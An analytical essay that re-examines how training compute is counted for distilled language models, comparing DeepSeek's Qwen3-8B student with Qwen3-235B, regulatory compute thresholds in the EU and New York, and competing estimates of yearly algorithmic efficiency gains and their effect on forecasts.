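In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from Lenovo, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) report a large saving in training compute from distillation. DeepSeek made the student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using traces from a later version of R1. The student scored 86.0 on AIME 2024. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B scored 85.7 and, by the study's estimate, took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train.

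For the student's side of that ratio, Wani and colleagues added the compute for generating the training samples to the compute for fine-tuning on them. They assumed that the teacher, which has 685 billion parameters, wrote 800,000 samples of 750 tokens each, or 600 million tokens. Generating these took 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and one pass of fine-tuning took another 0.3 × 10²⁰, for a total of 8.5 × 10²⁰. For Qwen3-235B, they multiplied 235 billion parameters by 36 trillion pre-training tokens and by six, which gives 5.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

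The ratio therefore compares the last stage of one model with the whole pre-training of another. The paper's main table lists the student's base model (1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and the teacher (5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) separately, but the 60,000 includes neither. The abstract also claims that creating the distilled model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training the ordinary Qwen3-8B. That number is the base model's pre-training compute divided by the compute for the later stages. Since the student can't exist without the base model, the number shows how small the last stage is, not how much compute was saved.

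The figure for Qwen3-235B is also too high. The model is a mixture of experts with 22 billion parameters active per token, which lowers the pre-training estimate to 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the published one. Wani and colleagues seem to have counted only active parameters for DeepSeek's models. Their 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 would imply about 15 trillion training tokens if only the 37 billion active parameters are counted, but less than a trillion if all 671 billion are.

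The errors in the published compute figure for the student largely cancel out. Counting all of the teacher's parameters overstates the compute for generating the traces by a factor of 18. But Epoch AI estimates R1's traces at about 5,000 tokens each, not 750, and DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data when it trained R1's earlier students. With 5,000 tokens per trace and two passes, generating the traces and fine-tuning the student take a total of 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not far from the published 8.5 × 10²⁰.

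The match between the AIME scores is weaker than it looks. The 0.3-point gap is about a tenth of one question, but Wani and colleagues tested the distilled model themselves and took Qwen3-235B's score from published reports. The ordinary Qwen3-8B already scored 76, so distillation accounts for about three questions out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, the ordinary model scored 62, the distilled model 61.1 and Qwen3-235B 71.1.

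### The same comparison under three rules

The corrected entries are below. Applying DeepSeek's figures for the number and length of traces to this student is an assumption, because DeepSeek gave them for the first R1 students.

| Entry | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student (F) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 8 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens (assumed) × 2 passes (assumed) |
| Writing the traces (G) | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 4 billion tokens (assumed), no discarded traces (assumed) |
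| Pre-training Qwen3-8B (B) | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 8 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens |
| Training the teacher (T) | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Wani and colleagues' estimate |
| Pre-training Qwen3-235B | 4.75 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 22 billion active parameters × 36 trillion tokens |

The next table shows Qwen3-235B's compute divided by the student's under each rule. A value below 1 means the student took more compute than Qwen3-235B.

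| Rule | Student's compute (FLOP) | Qwen3-235B's compute ÷ student's |
|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 60,000 |
| Marginal compute (F) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 |
| Marginal compute and traces (F + G) | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 |
| Lineage compute, teacher in full | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 |
| Teacher shared among 10 students (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |
| Teacher shared among 100 students (assumed) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |
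| Teacher and base model both shared among 100 (assumed) | 7.0 × 10²² | 68 |

The assumptions about traces affect mainly the marginal figures. Traces twice as long would halve the 12,000 but change the lineage total by about one part in 10,000. The lineage total depends much more on the teacher's compute, which is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 would raise the 0.7 to 0.8.

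Reinforcement learning was probably a small part of the teacher's total compute. Even if all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million or so attempts had run to the highest limit of 65,536 tokens, generating and training on them would have taken about 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. R1's later stages would add to this. If T included only V3's pre-training, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the ratio would still be just over 0.9.

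Lineage compute should also be counted for both models. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B partly on text from other models, its total is too low as well. The totals omit Alibaba's post-training of both Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

### Which question each rule answers

Marginal compute is the additional compute a follower needs to get this ability, given what others have already released. Both Qwen3-8B and R1 are free to download. At the speed Wani and colleagues assume for an Nvidia H100 chip, generating the traces and fine-tuning take about 500 chip-hours, while pre-training Qwen3-8B takes about 1.3 million. A university group can afford the first but probably not the second.

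The follower's compute figure applies only while a good teacher model is available. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could restrict their strongest models to internal use or selected customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as in the R1 traces. A serious effort to follow the frontier may therefore take much more marginal compute than the 8-billion-parameter example.

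For a developer starting from nothing, the relevant figure is lineage compute, which includes training the teacher. By that count, the small student took about one and a half times as much compute as Qwen3-235B. The developer also ends up with the teacher, which is the better model, scoring 91.4 on AIME 2024 and 81 on GPQA Diamond.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students gives a figure closer to the total compute society uses per capable model. Each student's share is T/n, where T is the teacher's compute and n is the number of students, but choosing n is mostly guesswork. DeepSeek alone released at least six students of the original R1, and other groups trained more. The choice of n matters little beyond the first few students. With two students, each already takes slightly less compute than Qwen3-235B. With three, each student's share of the teacher's compute is about the same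 as the compute for pre-training its own base model. With more than three, the base model accounts for most of each student's compute.

The saving can't exceed a factor of 2.75 under this rule unless the base model's compute is shared too. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the limit is the ratio of their active parameters, 22 billion to 8 billion. Even if the teacher's compute is counted as zero, this student saves only what any smaller model would save by training on the same text. The fine-tuning is so short that its compute is negligible.

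Epoch AI arrived at a similar saving from different evidence. Its essay cites Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, which beat the best open models of its scale on several tests with a sixth of the tokens. The essay's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can get a developer close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Much larger savings are possible on a narrow set of tests.

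### When use takes back the saving

Longer traces and repeated attempts move compute from training to use. The 8-billion-parameter student takes 16 billion operations per token and Qwen3-235B takes 44 billion. The student uses less compute per answer as long as it writes fewer than 2.75 times as many tokens across all its attempts.

If Qwen3-235B answers each question once, using an assumed 10,000 tokens, each answer takes 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If 100 students share the teacher, the student's training saved about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how many answers would take that much compute to generate.

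| Student's answer (all assumed) | FLOP per answer | Extra compared with Qwen3-235B | Answers until the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt, 10,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | None | Never |
| 1 attempt, 30,000 tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 × 10¹⁴ | 74 billion |
| 8 attempts, 10,000 tokens each | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 billion |
| 32 attempts, 10,000 tokens each | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 630 million |
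| 32 attempts, 30,000 tokens each | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 200 million |

VibeThinker-3B's best scores come from 32 attempts per question. A service that gave the student 32 attempts on each of ten million questions a day would lose the whole compute saving in about nine weeks. It could avoid this by repeating attempts only on hard questions. With 10,000-token traces, the student still uses less compute on average than Qwen3-235B if no more than about 5% of questions get 32 attempts and the rest get one.

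The student's full lineage compute is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP higher than Qwen3-235B's, but the student uses 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP less for each single-attempt answer of equal length. Including the compute used for answers, the two totals are equal after about 8 billion answers, and the student's is lower from then on.

Training a small student may not save a follower any training compute, because Qwen3-235B is also an open model that the follower can download. That leaves only the compute per answer to compare. The student also needs less memory, which FLOP counts don't measure. The larger model uses 22 billion parameters at a time but has to keep all 235 billion in memory, about 30 times as many as the student.

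### How the law counts

In the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count the compute used to train any weights they reuse. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. They can leave out failed experiments and the training of a distillation teacher. The total is therefore F + G + B, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's student, and even its full lineage would stay under the limit. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which covers only compute that directly updates the parameters and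 so excludes synthetic data generation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed this threshold as current in July 2026. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on R1's traces took about 0.02% of the model's original training compute.

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful models, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act dropped both the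 dollar threshold and the distillation clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A distilled model should now fall under the act only if it exceeds the compute threshold itself. The old clause would not have covered models distilled from R1, because R1 was too small. But it could have covered a model distilled from xAI's Grok 3, which Wani and colleagues put at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the distilled model used far less compute.

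## Effective-compute estimates and forecasts

Forecasters, like regulators, must decide how much of the compute behind a model to count. Most do so implicitly when they choose an estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient. According to step 5 of the argument from small models, estimates based on models that could copy a stronger one overstate progress at the frontier. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 57-fold a year, and the size of the error depends on how much of that range comes from copying.

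### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the reduction in training compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. If the first model to reach a test score used 10²⁵ FLOP, and another model reached it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress at that score was tenfold. Measuring it requires release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

Frontier progress is how many times as much compute last year's methods would need to equal this year's largest model. It is harder to measure because a direct test would mean training at that scale with last year's methods, and no developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it expects to be worse. Researchers instead train small models with the older methods and extrapolate the scaling law to larger ones, or fit a statistical model to published results.

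The two rates would be the same if better methods cut the compute for every level of capability by the same factor, but distillation doesn't do this. Epoch AI points out that if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a developer match that model's abilities with less compute, but not exceed them with 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute assumes that a developer can always turn a saving into extra capability, which fails for distillation because the saving ends at the level of the best available teacher.

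### Estimates from scaling laws

The usual estimate that algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study measured how well models predict ordinary text. Training on synthetic mathematics problems or reasoning traces improves this very little, so the estimate can include hardly any of the benefit of distillation.

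In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with test scores. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many tests on one scale and relates a model's score C to its training compute F by

C = k log₁₀ F + b,

where k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb points in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k).

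The result is very sensitive to k. If b rises by 7.8 points a year, efficiency improves 6-fold a year when k is 10, 36-fold when k is 5, and 2.5-fold when k is 20. The researchers estimated k from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Their main estimate of the efficiency gain was 6-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family. Another statistical method gave 20-fold, and tracking the least compute used at each score gave about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

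The estimates exclude models known to be distilled, because a distilled model's own training compute does not explain its score. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data. Adding the known ones back changed the results little.

The two studies share a weakness. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led them, says one of his models assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and a fit to published results can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold growth a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

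### Tracking the most efficient model at each score

The highest widely discussed figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up directly by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. For each of several score thresholds, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

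The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 16. An average that used Scher's own weights for the thresholds was 1.76, or a factor of 57. The table shows how much the result varied:

| Score threshold | Models that set the trend | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
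| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7 times |

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. Leaving out this one threshold lowers the weighted figure from 57 to about 25. Epoch AI describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a rate of 5¹², or 244 million times a year.

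Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted figure fell to 44, so these two models were not the main cause of the result. Critics had suspected that inefficient models explained all of it. Many people believe that xAI and Meta made up for less efficient methods with a great deal of compute, so a later model that matches Grok 3 with much less compute may only show that its developer was already more efficient. The critics wanted separate figures for catching up with inefficient developers and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

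The wide spread of results remains a problem, and Scher accepts that his method can't support a precise number. His overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Test scores can also rise for reasons other than more efficient training. Later models have had more chance to absorb test questions, and their developers aim more directly at the tests. Reasoning models also shift compute from training to use. Scher's own check was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and beat it. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens at a similar price per token. Scher replied that reasoning training is a real improvement in methods, and that running costs are small for the dangerous uses that worry him most.

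The two sides ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. One of his critics predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. Checking either forecast would require scoring new models on the 2025 version of the index, because its set of tests changes.

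Unlike the scaling-law studies, MIRI's estimate places no restriction on distillation or synthetic data. The compute figures mostly cover the model's own pre-training and leave out the teacher, so the estimate includes the benefit of distillation but almost none of its compute. Scher defends this by arguing that existing models will normally be available to help train later ones. He is right if the question is how soon others can match a given model.

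### Better data or better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI doubts that changes to the network and the training algorithm could account for so large a gain. It credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain comes from data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on specialist data suppliers such as Surge AI, whose revenue has passed $1 billion.

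Alibaba's Qwen3 fits this account. Its network design is very similar to that of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, but Qwen3 scores far higher. Llama 2 would probably be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts, but standard tests don't include such questions. If Millidge is right, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from training text that increasingly resembles the tests, which would also explain why scores for obscure facts have hardly risen at a given model size.

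Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of newer training recipes and newer text. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with equal compute of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times as much.

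Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times found by multiplying the two gains. They add that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different figures, because other ways of preparing the data would probably work better for those tests.

The experiment also does not cover everything that Millidge means by data, because the newer text collections are better selections from the web and Patel and Han did not test synthetic text. They also expect careful selection to matter less for frontier models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text than small models do. Frontier developers also train on so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat the remainder dozens of times. If they are right, some of the gain from curated data is also larger for followers than for the frontier.

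Epoch AI accepts that data explains much of the progress but is unsure whether this explanation fits the estimates, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Another explanation is that a few old ideas bring larger gains as training runs grow. Ho and colleagues' 2024 result implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT started from this result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most components gave a gain of less than 2 times. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9 times over an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains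 would have given 21.7.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017 training runs, the Transformer's advantage was about 77 times. At the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, even an early Transformer recipe had an advantage of 352 times. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance, whose gains both grow with scale.

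The remaining gap of 6.5 between this total and Ho and colleagues' could come from data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not vary, from innovations they did not test, or from the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from them to a scale five orders of magnitude larger.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of progress depends on which model the new ones are compared with. They consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built with the same methods. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

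The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs. The extrapolation has compute growing 4.1 times a year, so the advantage over an LSTM slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage would not grow if compute stayed constant.

Many forecasts treat compute and efficiency as separate factors, which is a problem if compute growth slows. Suppose it falls from 5-fold to 2-fold a year. If efficiency still improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 6-fold a year, or about 1,300-fold in four years. If the efficiency gains were a by-product of compute growth, they fall to about 1.6-fold a year, and effective compute grows only about 100-fold in four years.

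Distillation does the opposite, saving the most compute for models far below the frontier and none for a model without a teacher. A single yearly factor can't describe both effects.

### A one-time saving measured as a rate

The invention of distillation gave small models a large jump over earlier small models, but that does not by itself mean they kept improving faster afterward. For example, if Google's Flash models improve by about as much per generation as its larger Pro models, distillation adds nothing to the rate of improvement after the first generation.

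The counterargument is that teachers keep improving. A 50-billion-parameter model distilled from this year's best model should be better than one distilled from last year's. Developers can therefore reach a given level of ability with smaller and smaller students, and the compute needed to do so continues to fall.

Both sides can be right, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose that ordinary methods improve 3 times a year, and that once any model has an ability, distillation lets followers reach it with a tenth of the compute they would otherwise need. The first model takes 10²⁵ FLOP:

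| Years since the first model | Without distillation | With distillation | Average yearly fall, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 30 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9.5 times |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² | 5.3 times |

The tenfold saving happens once for this ability, and after the first year the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, as before. Each new level of ability brings its own one-time saving, so a researcher who measures only the newest levels over short periods will always see fast progress, even though distillation does not speed up the underlying rate.

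MIRI had to work with periods of this length. At the threshold of 30, which covers less than nine months, a yearly rate of 3 combined with a one-time saving of about 3.4 would give the measured 17. At the threshold of 20, which covers 28 months, the one-time saving would have to be about 12. Reasoning training arrived in the same period and would have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that it gives about a tenfold saving on tests such as GPQA and MATH. So the data can't show how much of the saving came from teachers.

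A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. His project nanochat trains a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. This reduction includes the effects of cheaper chips and much better training text.

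Better teachers could increase the one-time saving over time, but probably only up to a point. Models distilled from R1 performed steadily worse at smaller sizes, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

### Four years of compounding

Bengio and colleagues put growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5 times a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. The table combines this with each estimate of efficiency:

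| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Published range | Distillation and synthetic data | Orders of magnitude of effective compute a year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | Not included | 0.9 | 3,800 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | None | Not included | 1.0 | 12,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Hardly any | 1.2 | 51,000 times |
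| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | Known distilled models left out | 1.5 | 810,000 times |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Included | 1.9 | 41 million times |

With a gain of 3 times a year, effective compute grows by 0.70 + 0.48, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. With a gain of 16 times a year, it grows by 0.70 + 1.20, or about 1.9. After four years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 800. A forecaster who uses 16 expects the frontier to take about two and a half years to reach the level that a forecaster who uses 3 expects after four years.

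If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run in four years will use 625 times today's compute. The higher figure overstates that run's efficiency to the extent that it includes gains from distillation. To benefit from distillation as followers do, the run's developer would need a teacher that already had the abilities the run was meant to produce. Only better algorithms, better filtering and reinforcement learning, which the run can use, belong in its efficiency term.

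The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting how widely an existing ability will spread. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. At the frontier rate, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year, so matching it in two years will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the catch-up rate, a factor of 16 each year, it will take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 25 times below the threshold. A regulator who used the frontier rate would underestimate how many developers could soon build such a model.

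Bengio and colleagues quote efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year. They also say that, at the upper end of current estimates, models could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a gain of 6 times a year would cut compute by a factor of about 1,300 over four years, while a cut of 10 to 100 times over the same period works out to a gain of roughly 2 to 3 times a year.

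The rate of efficiency gains also matters for predictions of what happens when AI systems automate AI research. Models of this process use a parameter r, defined so that doubling the total research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, progress can speed up without more compute. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates of r assumed efficiency gains of 3 times a year, and that its own guess of 10 times a year would raise those estimates several-fold.

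An AI system that improves itself at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Any part of the 10 that comes from distillation should therefore not count towards r, and neither should gains that appear only because training runs are growing. Ho concluded that runaway self-improvement is less likely than he had thought before reviewing the evidence, mainly because of this dependence on compute.

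### Whether distillation can raise the frontier

Distillation can't raise the frontier directly, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but it may do so indirectly if each large model improves the training data of the next, as in Karpathy's staircase. In that case, some of the gain should count toward the frontier rate.

How well curated data and distillation work at the frontier is uncertain. Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics, but Phi-4 was a 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o was no longer the strongest model available in those subjects. Patel and Han consider the value of synthetic data a crucial open question, since developers who keep selecting text from the web will eventually run out of good text.

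Answer checks make the indirect route more plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe models trained on millions of self-generated reasoning chains with verifiable steps. This training needs no stronger teacher because the checks supply information that the model lacked. In subjects without reliable checks, such as strategic planning or creative writing, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Distillation should therefore raise the frontier most in mathematics and code, where small models have also come closest to large ones.

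GPT-5 is the best-known case of a frontier model that took less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI news publication Transformer, earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last, and another such step would have taken GPT-5's pre-training to 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including GPQA Diamond.

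GPT-4.5 still seems to have benefited from its size. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored on or above the trend, but OpenAI had found a better use for additional compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI was disappointed because it thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

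OpenAI has not disclosed how much GPT-5 learned from a teacher model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and GPT-5, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone produced 18 months of gains. If so, GPT-5 is evidence that frontier models can improve without a larger model to copy. But Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 did too, its training compute understates the total compute needed to produce it, as it does for small distilled models.

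Unreleased teacher models make this problem worse. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger teacher that was still in training. If a developer keeps such a teacher private, outsiders see a released model that scores surprisingly well for its compute and mistake this for frontier progress, when the true frontier model is the teacher. Even estimates based only on the strongest released models can therefore include some catch-up progress.

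### The gain from the next order of magnitude

If the discovery claim is right, the scores of small models are a poor guide to how much a frontier model would gain from ten times more compute. Suppose that, with the same methods, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40 and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The developer then distils the large model into the small one, raising the small model's score to 55. Each tenfold increase now appears to add only 2.5 points, although the large model has not changed.

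A forecaster who used this flatter line would expect too little from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same line would inflate estimates of efficiency progress, because a smaller k turns any given rise in b into a larger yearly factor. To avoid both errors, a forecaster has to estimate k from models trained without a stronger teacher. Llama 3 is useful for this because its models were released close together, but if the smaller ones learned from the larger ones, the estimate would be too low.

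A large training run may also be worth more than the model's own scores suggest, because the model's outputs can help train smaller models and the developer can use it to prepare data for the next run. But a lead over competitors that took ten times the compute to build may last only until they have trained on enough of the model's outputs.

The size of step 5's correction depends on how often small models could have learned the skill without a teacher. Qwen2-Math-7B learned some competition mathematics this way, through reinforcement learning. When this is possible, the saving doesn't require a larger model, and frontier runs can use the same method. Otherwise, the saving is available only after someone has trained the larger model.

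A long pause in the growth of the largest training runs would help show whether followers depend on stronger teachers. If they do, they would continue to catch up for a while and then slow to the rate at which methods improve without one. If they don't, the compute needed for a given score would keep falling at the faster rate.
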